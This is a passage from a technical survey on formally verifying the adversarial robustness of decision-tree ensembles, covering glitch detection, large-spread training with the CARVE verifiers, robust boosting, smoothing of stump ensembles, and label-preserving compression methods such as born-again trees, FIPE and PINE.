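A glitch is a sudden reversal in a model's output as one feature steadily increases. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a university that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in one feature, with x in the middle and its output either above both of the others or below both. Its magnitude is

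min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻|.

In the earlier four-stump example, the score from x₁ rises from +0.1 to +0.8 at x₁ = 0.50 and drops to +0.2 at x₁ = 0.70. The smaller change is 0.6 and the outer inputs must be just over 0.20 apart, so the magnitude is just under 3.

A glitch needs two thresholds on the same feature, one on each side of the middle input. A single tree can provide both if it splits the feature twice and outputs, say, −1, +1 and −1 on the three resulting intervals, although Chandra and colleagues state that the thresholds must come from different trees.

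Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. The proof encodes a 3-SAT formula with m clauses as an ensemble with two trees per clause and an added control feature. One tree in each pair is active at low values of that feature and the other at high values, while all the trees output 0 in between. The sum of the tree outputs can fall from m to 0 and return to m only if a single assignment of the variables satisfies all m clauses.

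Chandra and colleagues' tool, Vikriti, uses MILP with three copies of the ensemble. It also requires the predicted label to change and change back. They tested 15 models with 4 to 1,000 trees, searching one feature at a time for glitches of magnitude at least 0.001. Each search had a 5,000-second limit, and the average times exclude timeouts.

| Model | Trees | Depth | Features with a glitch | Features without | Timeouts | Average time |
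|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 s |
| ijcnn1, robust | 60 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 29 s |
| Web spam, robust | 100 | 8 | 68 | 7 | 1 | 716 s |
| Steel defects | 500 | 5 | 19 | 2 | 0 | 585 s |
| Heart failure | 700 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 626 s |
| Digits, two classes | 1,000 | 4 | 249 | 106 | 2 | 216 s |

Vikriti found glitches in nearly three quarters of the features searched. It also proved that 106 features of the 1,000-tree model have none. Some of those proofs may have been easy, because a feature with fewer than two thresholds can't have a glitch. Finding a model's largest glitch was harder, and the search timed out on five models, one of which had only 60 trees of depth 3.

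Glitches may be a better sign of a faulty model than ordinary robustness violations. Chandra and colleagues found 258 violations but only 34 glitches near 2,200 test inputs for the robust ijcnn1 model. For 35 of the violations, nearby training examples had different labels, so we would expect a decision boundary there.

A search over the whole space can also report glitches that no real input would trigger. In a breast-cancer model, the predicted probability of malignancy went from 0.80 to 0.29 and back to 0.71 as one measurement of cell shape rose from 0.0507 to 0.0539. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. But the example also had a value of −0.6 for the standard error of the cell radius, and a standard error can't be negative.

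A model without glitches isn't necessarily robust. The toy filter has no glitches because its score never falls when either feature increases, yet lowering x₁ by 0.10 gets the message at (0.60, 0.50) past the filter.

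## Training ensembles that are cheap to verify

The verifiers in the previous sections accept any ensemble, but each is slow on some of them. In 2023, Calzavara and colleagues proposed verifiable learning, in which the training algorithm produces only ensembles that a fast exact verifier can handle.

They chose large-spread ensembles. An ensemble is large-spread for a radius ε if thresholds on the same feature in different trees always lie more than 2ε apart. If ε is 0.10, for example, two trees may split a feature at 0.30 and 0.55, but not at 0.30 and 0.45. Thresholds within the same tree can be any distance apart.

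### Why attacks on different trees add up

Suppose an attacker can flip a tree by changing the input x by at most ε. The smallest change that does this alters a feature only to cross a threshold. If it alters feature j, the tree must have a threshold v on that feature with |v − xⱼ| ≤ ε. If the smallest change for a second tree altered the same feature, that tree would have a threshold v′ with |v′ − xⱼ| ≤ ε, and then

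|v − v′| ≤ |v − xⱼ| + |xⱼ − v′| ≤ 2ε.

The large-spread condition rules this out, so the smallest changes for different trees always alter different features.

These changes also don't interfere with each other. If one tree has a threshold on feature j within ε of xⱼ, every other tree's thresholds on that feature are more than ε away from xⱼ, so the attacker can't alter those trees' paths by changing feature j. An attacker who adds the changes together therefore flips all the trees at once, provided the total stays within ε. In the earlier three-tree example, the thresholds at 10 and 12 were too close, and the two changes cancelled out.

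Adding together the smallest changes that flip each tree gives the smallest change that flips them all. This is because any change that flips several trees can be divided into parts that share no features, with each part flipping one tree, and each part is at least as large as the smallest change for its tree.

Because the changes use different features, a verifier can compute the size of the combined change from one number per tree.

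| Norm | Size of the combined change |
|---|---|
| L-infinity | largest of the separate sizes |
| L1 | sum of the sizes |
| L2 | square root of the sum of their squares |
| L0 | sum of the numbers of features changed |

The L0 norm needs the stricter condition that different trees share no features. An L0 attacker can change a feature's value by any amount, so no gap between thresholds is wide enough.

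### Verifying a majority vote

For an ensemble with an odd number of trees that classifies the input correctly, the algorithm has three steps:

1. For each tree, find the size of the smallest change within ε that produces the wrong label. Record 0 if the tree is already wrong, and infinity if no such change exists.
2. If fewer than (K + 1)/2 trees have a finite value, the input is robust.
3. Otherwise, sort the values and combine the smallest (K + 1)/2 of them. The input is robust if the result is greater than ε.

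Taking the smallest values is optimal for the attacker because every tree has one vote. The first step takes O(N) time, where N is the total number of nodes, and sorting takes O(K log K), so the whole algorithm takes O(N + K log K). For 101 full trees of depth 6, that is about 13,500 basic steps, whereas there are about 10¹⁸² combinations of leaves.

In the next example, five trees classify a message as spam. The message's five features all equal 0.50, and ε is 0.10. Each tree outputs "not spam" only under the condition shown.

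| Tree | Condition for "not spam" | L-infinity | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ ≤ 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | x₂ ≤ 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | x₃ ≤ 0.45 and x₄ ≤ 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.054 |
| 4 | x₅ ≤ 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 | x₁ ≤ 0.20 | out of reach | out of reach | out of reach |
| Three smallest, combined | | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.073 |

Trees 1 and 5 both split x₁, but their thresholds are 0.26 apart, which is more than 2ε. The attacker has to flip three trees, and trees 1, 2 and 3 require the smallest changes. The combined change is within the radius in the L-infinity and L2 norms, so the attack succeeds, but it is too large in the L1 norm, so the message is robust in that norm. When an attack succeeds, the size of the combined change is also the exact value of r*, so no binary search is needed.

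In the L-infinity norm, the verifier can skip the sorting. Every finite value is at most ε, so their maximum is too, and the verifier only has to count the trees that an attacker can flip. This tree-by-tree check is exact for a large-spread ensemble, though it can be inconclusive for an ordinary one.

### Verifying a boosted ensemble

The trees of a boosted model contribute different amounts to the score, so attacking the easiest trees may not do the most damage. In the 2025 version of their paper on boosted ensembles, Calzavara and colleagues give each reachable leaf a gain, which is how far the total score moves towards the wrong class if the input reaches that leaf instead of its original one.

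In the L-infinity norm, the attacker can reach the leaf with the largest gain in every tree at once. The verifier adds up these gains and checks whether they would push the score past the cut-off, which takes O(N) time.

The calculation is equivalent to adding up each tree's worst output within the ball. This sum is only a bound for ordinary ensembles, but the large-spread condition makes it exact. A verifier that starts with this sum, as VoTE does, would therefore prove the robustness of every robust input of a large-spread model in its first step. So the speed comes mainly from how the model was trained, and a specialised verifier is not essential in this norm.

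In the other norms, the attacker has to divide a limited budget among the trees. The subset-sum proof described earlier shows that this remains NP-hard in L1 even for large-spread ensembles. Calzavara and colleagues solve it with the standard table method for knapsack problems. The entry M[i, q] is the largest total gain the attacker can get from the first i trees with a budget of q:

M[0, q] = 0

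M[i, q] = max{ M[i − 1, q], M[i − 1, q − cost] + gain },

where the second term covers every leaf of tree i that costs at most q. The first term leaves tree i alone. Each row adds at most one leaf, because an input reaches only one leaf per tree.

For example, suppose three trees give a message a score of 1.1, and the attacker may change a limited number of features. Changing one feature lowers tree 1's output by 0.3, and changing two lowers it by 0.8. Lowering tree 2's output by 0.4 requires changing one feature, and lowering tree 3's by 0.7 requires changing two.

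| Trees considered | 0 features | 1 feature | 2 features | 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

By changing two features, the attacker can lower the score only to 0.3, so the message is robust. With three changes, the attacker can alter two features used by tree 1 and one used by tree 2, which lowers the score to −0.1 and changes the prediction.

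For K trees with n leaves each, filling in the L0 table takes time proportional to K × n × the number of features the attacker may change. That number is at most d, so the running time is polynomial. The L0 hardness proof for large-spread ensembles, which fails for the reason given earlier, therefore can't be repaired unless P = NP.

In L1 and L2 the costs are not whole numbers, so the verifier multiplies them by a power of ten. A cost of 0.123 becomes 123, and an L1 radius of 0.15 becomes a budget of 150. For L2, the verifier uses the squares of the costs and the radius. With six decimal places instead of three, the same L1 radius would become a budget of 150,000, and the table would have a thousand times as many columns. The verifier can save time by rounding in the attacker's favour, as the method of Wang and colleagues does for stumps. The verifier is then still sound but no longer complete.

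### Pruning and shifting a trained forest

Calzavara and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to pick a large-spread forest of a given size from a collection of ordinarily trained trees, which would otherwise be the simplest way to get one. Their proof translates the clique problem into a choice of trees, with one tree for each node of the graph. For every pair of nodes without an edge between them, it creates a feature that both nodes' trees test at the same threshold, so two trees can belong to the same large-spread set only if an edge joins their nodes.

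For example, a graph with nodes A, B, C and D and edges AB, AC, BC and CD is missing the edges AD and BD. Trees A and D therefore share one feature, trees B and D share another, and tree C tests no features. The only large-spread set of three trees is A, B and C, which is also the only clique of three nodes.

A heuristic could get around this hardness, since a developer trains a model only once. But the experiments revealed a more basic problem. In ordinary random forests trained on the study's datasets, any two trees already broke the condition. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that this is because many trees split the same important features, often at the same thresholds. Selecting trees is therefore not enough, and their training tool, LSE, also moves thresholds:

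1. Train an ordinary forest with two to six times as many trees as needed.
2. Pick one tree at random to start the new ensemble.
3. From the remaining trees, choose the one with the fewest features that break the condition when combined with the ensemble so far.
4. For each pair of thresholds that are too close, lower the smaller one and raise the larger one by a random amount.
5. Repeat step 4 until no conflicts remain, or discard the new tree after a set number of rounds (100 or 500 in the experiments).
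6. Return to step 3 until the ensemble has K trees.

Suppose ε is 0.015 and two trees split the same feature at 0.50. Their thresholds must be more than 0.03 apart, so the tool might move them to 0.48 and 0.52. This can create new conflicts with other trees, so the procedure needs several rounds. The leaves keep their original labels even though slightly different inputs now reach them, so repeated shifts can reduce accuracy.

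The procedure can run out of trees before it reaches K. To make this less likely, a developer can divide the features into groups, train a smaller large-spread forest on each group, and merge the results. Trees from different groups share no features, so they can't conflict, but no tree can combine features from different groups. The best 101-tree models for web spam used five or six groups, while most of the models for the other datasets used one.

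Training time rises steeply with the number of trees and the radius. In 2023, the slowest forest of 75 trees took 145 seconds to train. At the largest radius, a forest of 101 trees took 137 seconds to train on handwritten digits and about half an hour on web spam. Many web-spam features have values concentrated near zero, so the original thresholds are close together and hard to separate.

### Blocking thresholds during boosting

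For boosted models, Calzavara and colleagues enforced the condition during training. They modified LightGBM, a widely used boosting library, to record the thresholds of each completed tree. Later trees can't split a feature within 2ε of a recorded threshold. If the first tree splits a feature at 0.50 and ε is 0.015, later trees can't split it anywhere from 0.47 to 0.53.

Each new tree has fewer splits to choose from, and training may stop early if none are left. But the algorithm never moves a threshold after choosing it, so the leaf scores match the final splits. Later trees can also correct errors that the restriction causes in earlier ones.

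This difference matters for accuracy. The next table compares ordinary forests with both kinds of large-spread model, at the largest radius tested for the forests. All the models have 101 trees, with a maximum depth of 6 for the forests and up to 64 leaves for the boosted trees. Robustness means verified robustness in the L-infinity norm, and a range means that SILVA reached its one-second limit on some inputs.

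| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy, ordinary forest | Accuracy, large-spread forest | Accuracy, large-spread boosted | Robustness, ordinary forest | Robustness, large-spread forest | Robustness, large-spread boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
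| Malware (REWEMA) | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | not tested | 0.78 | 0.88 | not tested |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

On web spam, the large-spread forest was 9 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary forest, but the large-spread boosted model was more accurate than both. The large-spread condition alone therefore can't explain the forest's loss of accuracy here. Training the trees independently and then shifting their thresholds seems to have reduced accuracy more.

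The largest loss was on REWEMA, a malware dataset with 630 features, where accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.88. Accuracy was already down to 0.89 at the smallest radius, 0.005, so the large radius was not the main cause. An ordinary forest of 25 trees of depth 4 also had an accuracy of 0.88, so the large-spread condition cancelled out the benefit of a larger forest. Calzavara and colleagues found that the ordinary model relied heavily on a few numerical features, while the large-spread model gave more weight to categorical ones. Small numerical changes are less likely to affect categorical features, which may be why the large-spread model lost almost no accuracy under attack.

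Tuning may also explain part of the forests' gains in robustness. Calzavara and colleagues tuned the large-spread forests to maximise the average of accuracy and robustness, but tuned the boosted models for accuracy alone.

They also compared large-spread boosted models with ordinary boosted models of up to 500 trees. In the L-infinity norm, the two had the same accuracy on all three datasets. In the L0 and L1 norms, the large-spread models were up to 3 percentage points less accurate, with the largest losses on web spam. The robustness results were mixed. With up to three changed pixels, at least 96% of digit images were robust with the large-spread model, compared with at most 65% with the ordinary one. For clothing images at an L1 radius of 0.15, the large-spread model was less robust, with a robustness of 0.66 compared with 0.72. Calzavara and colleagues attribute such cases to the large-spread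 model being noticeably smaller than the ordinary one.

### Verification time for forests

In 2023, Calzavara and colleagues compared CARVE, the verifier for large-spread forests, with SILVA on the digits 2 and 6, with 101 trees of depth 6 and a radius of 0.015. Each tool had at most 60 seconds and 64 GB of memory per image, and the test set contained about 4,200 images.

| Verifier | Model | Total time | Peak memory | Unresolved images |
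|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILVA | ordinary forest | 14,448 s | 64 GB | 190 |
| CARVE | large-spread forest | 129 s | 0.03 GB | 0 |

CARVE was 112 times faster overall. Much of the difference comes from the 190 images SILVA left unresolved, which could account for up to 11,400 of its 14,448 seconds. Allowing SILVA three minutes per image reduced the number unresolved to 166, and allowing ten minutes resolved no more.

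CARVE can also verify the same forest exactly in other norms. For a large-spread forest of 25 trees trained on the digits, robustness at a radius of 0.015 was 0.83 in L-infinity, 0.88 in L2 and 0.93 in L1. The forest needs to be trained only once for all three norms, because the distance between two thresholds on one feature is the same in each.

The study compares two complete approaches: ordinary training followed by SILVA, and restricted training followed by CARVE. Because the verifiers ran on different models, the comparison does not measure how much faster CARVE's algorithm is. To separate the effect of the model from that of the verifier, the study would also have had to run SILVA on the large-spread forest.

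### Verification time for boosted models

CARVE-GBM is the corresponding verifier for boosted models. To test it, Calzavara and colleagues trained, for each large-spread model, an ordinary boosted model with the same number of trees and nodes. They verified the ordinary models with SILVA in the L-infinity norm and with MILP in L0 and L1. The 2024 preprint and the 2025 conference version report the same verification times, given in seconds for 500 inputs.

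| Dataset | Norm | Radius | SILVA or MILP, ordinary model | CARVE-GBM, large-spread model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses | L-infinity | 0.005 | 172 | 12 |
| T-shirts and dresses | L-infinity | 0.015 | 3,448 | 4 |
| T-shirts and dresses | L1 | 0.15 | 39 | 4 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | L-infinity | 0.01 | 1 | 13 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | L-infinity | 0.03 | 3 | 3 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | L0 | 3 features | 23 | 1 |
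| Web spam | L-infinity | 0.0004 | 216 | 5 |
| Web spam | L-infinity | 0.0008 | 2,142 | 4 |
| Web spam | L0 | 3 features | 902 | 2 |
| Web spam | L1 | 0.004 | 424 | 5 |

CARVE-GBM never took more than 13 seconds, while the ordinary models took from 1 second to almost an hour. Within a dataset, different radii involve different models, so the table doesn't show how a larger radius affects the time for a single model.

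On the digits in the L-infinity norm, SILVA was at least as fast as CARVE-GBM. Calzavara and colleagues had no clear explanation, but a comparison with their accuracy experiment suggests that model size was part of the reason. In that experiment, SILVA had ten seconds per image and left about 20% of the digit images unresolved at a radius of 0.03. It was verifying an ordinary model tuned for accuracy, whereas the ordinary model in the timing experiment had been matched in size to the large-spread model. If the tuned model was much larger, training a smaller ordinary model would have been enough to make the digits easy to verify. Matching the size did not make clothing and web spam easy to verify.

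Another experiment, on clothing images, varied the number of trees from about 50 to 125, with at most 32 leaves per tree. As before, CARVE-GBM ran on large-spread models and the existing verifiers ran on ordinary ones. CARVE-GBM took less than a second per input. It was about 10 times faster than the existing verifiers with the smallest ensembles and more than 400 times faster with the largest. The existing verifiers had a limit of 30 seconds per input, so the true differences may be larger.

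The same method can verify properties that don't involve a norm. Calzavara and colleagues trained large-spread models to detect spam accounts and spam links on Twitter, and checked three properties around each test input:

- changing one feature that spammers can alter cheaply, by any amount, moves the score by no more than a fixed limit
- changing all such features lowers the score by no more than a fixed limit
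- small changes to all features, measured in standard deviations, move the score only slightly

Every test input satisfied all three properties. Each check of a whole test set took between 1 and 12 seconds, and the larger test set had 63,401 links. Accuracy was at most 2 percentage points below that of ordinary boosted models. No existing tool could check these properties directly on the ordinary models, so we don't know whether those models would have satisfied them too.

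### The radius chosen in training

A large-spread model is also large-spread for any smaller radius, but not necessarily for a larger one. In the five-tree example, the two thresholds on x₁ are 0.26 apart, so the guarantee covers radii below 0.13. With a larger L1 radius, the verifier could wrongly certify an input as robust. Moving x₁ from 0.50 to 0.20, a distance of 0.30, flips both tree 1 and tree 5, but the algorithm would add the distances needed to flip each tree separately and get 0.34. A developer who later needs a guarantee for a larger radius may have to train a new model.

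CARVE assumes that its input is large-spread, so a user should check this first. They can do so in O(N log N) time by sorting each feature's thresholds and comparing neighbours from different trees.

The radius also limits how many trees can use a feature. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and each pair of thresholds must be more than 2ε apart, only a limited number of thresholds fit.

| Radius | Most trees that can split on one feature |
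|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 834 |
| 0.015 | 34 |
| 0.03 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 2 |

The practical limit is lower when most of a feature's values are close together, as in the web-spam data. Having few features also limits the size of the ensemble. With eight features and a radius of 0.05, at most ten trees can split on each feature, so an ensemble can have at most 80 trees, or 20 if every tree uses four features. The experiments with norms all used datasets with at least 254 features and L-infinity radii of at most 0.03, so they don't show how accurate large-spread models would be under tighter limits.

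### Training against a provable bound

Andriushchenko and Hein's 2019 method does not restrict thresholds. Ordinary boosting chooses each split to reduce the loss, a measure of error, on the training data. Their method instead reduces the worst loss an attacker could cause within the L-infinity ball around each training example.

Suppose a new stump outputs −0.3 if x₁ ≤ 0.50 and +0.4 otherwise, and a spam message in the training data has an x₁ of 0.52. Ordinary boosting would use the output +0.4. If ε is 0.05, an attacker can move the message across the threshold, so robust training may have to use −0.3. Robust training therefore favours thresholds with few training examples nearby, and leaf scores that do less damage when an attacker moves an example across a threshold.

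For stumps, the method uses the exact feature-by-feature minimum described earlier. A new stump changes the minimum for only one feature, so the algorithm can reuse the results for all the others when it compares possible splits.

For deeper trees, finding the exact minimum score at every training step would be too slow. The method instead stores the sum of the existing trees' worst outputs for each training example and adds the worst output of the new tree. This sum is never higher than the true minimum score, so training with it directly reduces an upper bound on the loss an attacker can cause.

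In the two-class results given earlier, models trained this way were far more robust than standard ones. On all ten digits, Andriushchenko and Hein proved that the model would misclassify at most 12.5% of the test inputs under any attack within a radius of 0.3. This radius is ten times the largest in the large-spread experiments on digits.

Both approaches rely on the same sum of worst outputs. For a large-spread ensemble in the L-infinity norm, the sum is exact for every input. With robust training, it was close to exact in the 2019 experiments, but this is not guaranteed for a new model. An exact verifier may still need a long search on the remaining inputs. Calzavara and colleagues suggest combining their large-spread condition with robust training, but did not test this.

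### Smoothing stump ensembles

Randomized smoothing replaces a model with a new one that predicts the label the original would give most often if random noise were added to the input. A small change to the input only slightly alters the probability of each label, so the new model's prediction is stable. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, no change smaller than

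σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

in the L2 norm can alter the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

For most models, nobody can calculate p exactly, so researchers usually estimate it from many noisy copies of the input. The resulting guarantee holds only with high probability. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) showed that p can be computed exactly for stumps.

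The method groups the stumps by feature. Each group's contribution to the score has only a few possible values, and the contributions are independent if the noise is independent across features. Suppose that, under noise, the stumps on x₁ contribute +0.5 with probability 0.9 and −0.2 with probability 0.1, and those on x₂ contribute +0.3 with probability 0.8 and −0.4 with probability 0.2.

| Total score | How it arises | Probability |
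|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | +0.5 and +0.3 | 0.72 |
| +0.1 | +0.5 and −0.4, or −0.2 and +0.3 | 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26 |
| −0.6 | −0.2 and −0.4 | 0.02 |

The score is positive with probability 0.98. With a σ of 0.1, the prediction can't change within an L2 distance of about 0.205.

With more features, the algorithm adds them one at a time and merges combinations that have the same total. Rounding the leaf scores to a fixed grid keeps the number of different totals small. The running time then depends mainly on the number of features and how fine the grid is, so the algorithm can handle even a very large number of stumps.

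In experiments on image and tabular data, the method of Horváth and colleagues proved robustness for more correct predictions than earlier methods for tree-based models did. It can also give guarantees that cover numerical and categorical features together. The guarantees apply to the smoothed model, whose predictions can differ from those of the original stumps.

Calzavara and colleagues point out that the method supports only stumps. A deeper tree can test several features, so its output depends on the noise in all of them. The contributions are then not independent, so adding them one feature at a time doesn't give the correct probability.

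## Compression that preserves the original predictions

Large-spread and robust training both produce a new model. A lender that already uses an ensemble F may not want one, because some applicants would get different decisions. The lender can instead find a smaller ensemble G that behaves like F, verify G, and apply the result to F.

### What a proof about the small model says about the original

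Suppose G and F give the same label to every input in Ball(x, ε). Then a verifier's proof that G's label is constant in the ball also holds for F, and any attack on G within the ball also works on F. If the two models agree on the whole input space, they have the same r* at every input and in every norm.

The toy filter with score-summing has such a replacement. The filter's score is positive wherever x₁ > 0.50 or x₂ > 0.70, and negative everywhere else. Tree A's own score is positive in exactly the same places, so G can be tree A, and the linear-time algorithm for one tree verifies the whole filter. For the message at (0.60, 0.50), tree A's only "not spam" leaf is 0.10 away, which equals the r* found earlier for all three trees.

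The scores of F and G don't have to match for this to work. At that message, F's score f is 1.3 and G's score g is 0.8. But if we know only that the scores differ by at most η in the ball, the proof needs some margin. Every input x′ in the ball satisfies f(x′) ≥ g(x′) − η, so for a positive label

min f ≥ min g − η,

and F is robust if min g > η. With η = 0.20, there are three possible outcomes.

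| Lowest g in the ball | Lowest f in the ball | Conclusion about F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | at least 0.15 | robust |
| 0.10 | between −0.10 and 0.30 | unknown |
| −0.30 | at most −0.10 | not robust |

A proof needs to bound the difference between the scores in only one direction. For a message at (0.40, 0.75) and a radius of 0.04, f is 0.9 and g is 0.4 throughout the ball. The scores differ by 0.5, which is more than G's margin, so the test fails. But f is higher than g, so a bound on g − f would have been enough to prove F robust.

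Computing η is a verification problem. If we negate the leaf scores of G's M trees and add those trees to F's K trees, we get an ensemble of K + M trees whose output is f − g, and η is the largest absolute value of this output in the ball. Computing η is in general at least as hard as verifying F. If G is a single leaf with a score c higher than any score of F, then η = c − min f, so computing η also gives min f.

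A rough upper bound on η takes less computation. If G keeps some of F's trees unchanged, those trees cancel in the difference between F and G, and the verifier can add up the extreme outputs of the remaining trees. This bound may be loose because a single input might not produce all of those extremes at once.

Comparing F and G separately in each ball therefore saves little. Faithful compression instead establishes once that F and G agree over a large region or the whole input space, and reuses that result for every input.

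### Born-again trees

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, replaced a forest with the smallest single tree that gives every possible input the same label. Their algorithm minimises the tree's depth as follows:

1. Cut the input space into cells along all the forest's thresholds.
2. Consider every region, meaning every box made up of adjacent cells. If all its cells have the same label, the region needs no splits and its depth D is 0.
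3. For any other region, try every threshold that crosses it:

   D(region) = min over thresholds of 1 + max{D(one half), D(other half)}.

4. Store each result, because different sequences of splits lead to the same regions. The best thresholds, starting from the whole space, form the new tree.

The toy filter has 9 cells and 36 regions. Splitting at x₁ = 0.50 leaves one half all spam, so that half has depth 0. The other half needs one more split, at x₂ = 0.70. The minimum depth is 2, and the result is tree A.

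Larger forests have too many regions to examine. Ten trees of depth 3 have up to 70 thresholds. Spread evenly over nine features, these would create about 3 × 10⁸ cells and 5 × 10¹⁴ regions. The algorithm can skip most of these regions because a region needs a tree at least as deep as any smaller region inside it does. As a threshold moves up, the part below it grows and the part above it shrinks, so a binary search can find the best threshold for each feature.

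The worst case is still exponential. Vidal and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find the smallest tree that agrees with the forest everywhere, or to check whether a given tree does.

The experiments used forests of ten trees of depth 3 on six datasets, with continuous features sorted into ten bins. The table gives averages over ten training runs. COMPAS contains criminal reoffending records, FICO contains credit applications, and HTRU2 contains possible pulsars.

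| Dataset | Leaves in forest | Leaves in shallowest tree | Time | Fewest leaves possible | Time | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 39 s | 890 | 1,381 s | 95.3% |
| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 0.01 s | 37 | 0.10 s | 66.0% |
| FICO | 47 | 71 | 0.05 s | 39 | 0.23 s | 69.7% |
| HTRU2 | 43 | 20 | 0.01 s | 12 | 0.01 s | 97.7% |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 0.91 s | 170 | 18 s | 74.6% |
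| Wheat seeds | 56 | 451 | 0.37 s | 215 | 6 s | 79.0% |

On three datasets, even the tree with the fewest leaves had 3 to 15 times as many leaves as the forest. The extra leaves make the tree harder to read but matter little for verification, because verifying a tree with 2,279 leaves and nine features takes about 20,000 comparisons per input.

Building the tree is the bottleneck. In tests on the credit data with up to 20 trees, construction time grew exponentially with the number of features but much more slowly with the number of trees. The new tree's depth can equal the sum of the original trees' depths, but in practice Vidal and colleagues found average depths of only 6 to 12.5 for forests whose tree depths add up to at most 30.

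A faster version still guarantees the original predictions, but not the smallest tree. It samples 1,000 cells in a region and chooses the split that best separates their labels. If all the sampled cells have the same label, an integer program either proves that every cell in the region has that label or finds one that doesn't. This version took 0.28 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 seconds to find a tree of minimum depth, and its trees were about 23% deeper than necessary.

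Vidal and colleagues also tried removing every split that has no training examples on one side. The average number of leaves fell from 567 to 33, while accuracy only fell from 80.4% to 80.3%. But the shortened tree can predict differently from the forest in regions with no training examples, and an attacker can move an input into one of those regions, so a robustness proof for the shortened tree doesn't apply to the forest.

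### Removing trees without changing any label

Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024), in *Free Lunch in the Forest*, kept the ensemble form. Their algorithm, FIPE, assigns new weights to F's trees and removes those with a weight of zero. It alternates between two steps:

1. For a finite list of inputs, choose weights that give each input the same label as F, with as few trees as possible.
2. Search the whole input space for an input that F and the reweighted ensemble label differently. If there is one, add it to the list and return to step 1. If there is none, the two models are functionally identical.

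The toy filter could take three rounds, starting from one message.

| Round | Input added to the list | F's score | Tree chosen | Disagreement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.50) | +1.3 | B | (0.60, 0.20), where B outputs −0.5 |
| 2 | (0.60, 0.20) | +0.5 | C | (0.40, 0.50), where C outputs +0.2 |
| 3 | (0.40, 0.50) | −0.1 | A | none |

The process always ends because the thresholds create only finitely many cells. The second step uses an MILP similar to the one for verification, but with no perturbation ball to exclude leaves. It needs only one copy of each tree, since both models contain the same trees with different weights. The solver can't handle strict inequalities, so the MILP covers only inputs where F's winning class leads by at least a small tolerance.

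Finding the smallest set of trees is NP-hard. A quicker version of the first step minimises the sum of the weights instead of the number of trees, which makes the problem a linear program. When the original ensemble had 50 trees, the two versions produced ensembles of the same size as each other on ten of eleven datasets. On radar data, the exact version took 4,475 seconds and the quicker one took 132.

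Emine and colleagues then applied the faster version to larger models trained with AdaBoost, an early boosting method that combines the trees' predictions by weighted vote. ELEC2 records electricity prices.

| Dataset | Trees left of 100 | Time | Trees left of 1,000 | Time | Accuracy with 1,000 trees, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 26 | 37 s | 45 | 15 min | 95.3% |
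| COMPAS | 13 | 39 s | 13 | 10 min | 66.7% |
| FICO | 18 | 107 s | 18 | 24 min | 71.6% |
| Diabetes | 36 | 61 s | 96 | 69 min | 74.7% |
| HTRU2 | 29 | 267 s | 99 | 5.2 h | 97.8% |
| ELEC2 | 20 | 120 s | 104 | 7.4 h | 81.2% |
| House prices | 55 | 25 min | 151 | 7.5 h | 87.1% |

Across all eleven datasets, FIPE reduced 100 trees to 28 on average, and 1,000 trees to 79. The new weights can differ greatly from the old ones. In one 200-tree credit model, a tree's weight rose from about 30 to about 1,300. Scores and probabilities therefore change, and only results about labels carry over to F. A proof that G's score moves by less than some limit would not establish a limit for F's score.

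These models probably consisted of stumps, because Emine and colleagues used scikit-learn, where stumps are the default for AdaBoost. The results for COMPAS and FICO fit this explanation. The datasets have 12 and 17 features, all yes/no, and FIPE left 13 and 18 trees. A sum of stumps on d yes/no features is a constant plus one term per feature, so d + 1 suitable stumps can reproduce it. If the models were stumps, FIPE achieved its largest reductions on ensembles that a verifier can already check in O(K log K) time in the L-infinity norm.

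FIPE removed far fewer trees from deeper models. *PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) applied the exact version of FIPE to boosted models with 30 trees of depth 2. It removed 35% of the trees on average over 12 datasets. On spam data, it took almost 15 minutes and removed an average of less than one tree.

### Agreement on plausible inputs only

Yajima and Matsui attribute these weak results to inputs that don't occur in practice. For example, FIPE has to preserve the label of a COMPAS record with both no prior offences and more than three. Their method, PINE, requires agreement only in a region of plausible inputs, which it constructs before pruning:

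1. Sort each continuous feature into four bins, and fit a Chow–Liu tree to part of the data. This is a probability model in which each feature depends directly on at most one other.
2. Give each input the score s(x) = −log p(x), where p(x) is the model's probability for its combination of bins. Unusual inputs have high scores.
3. Compute the scores of n further examples that played no part in the first step, and sort them. The threshold τ is the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
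4. Run FIPE, but search for disagreements only among inputs with s(x) ≤ τ.

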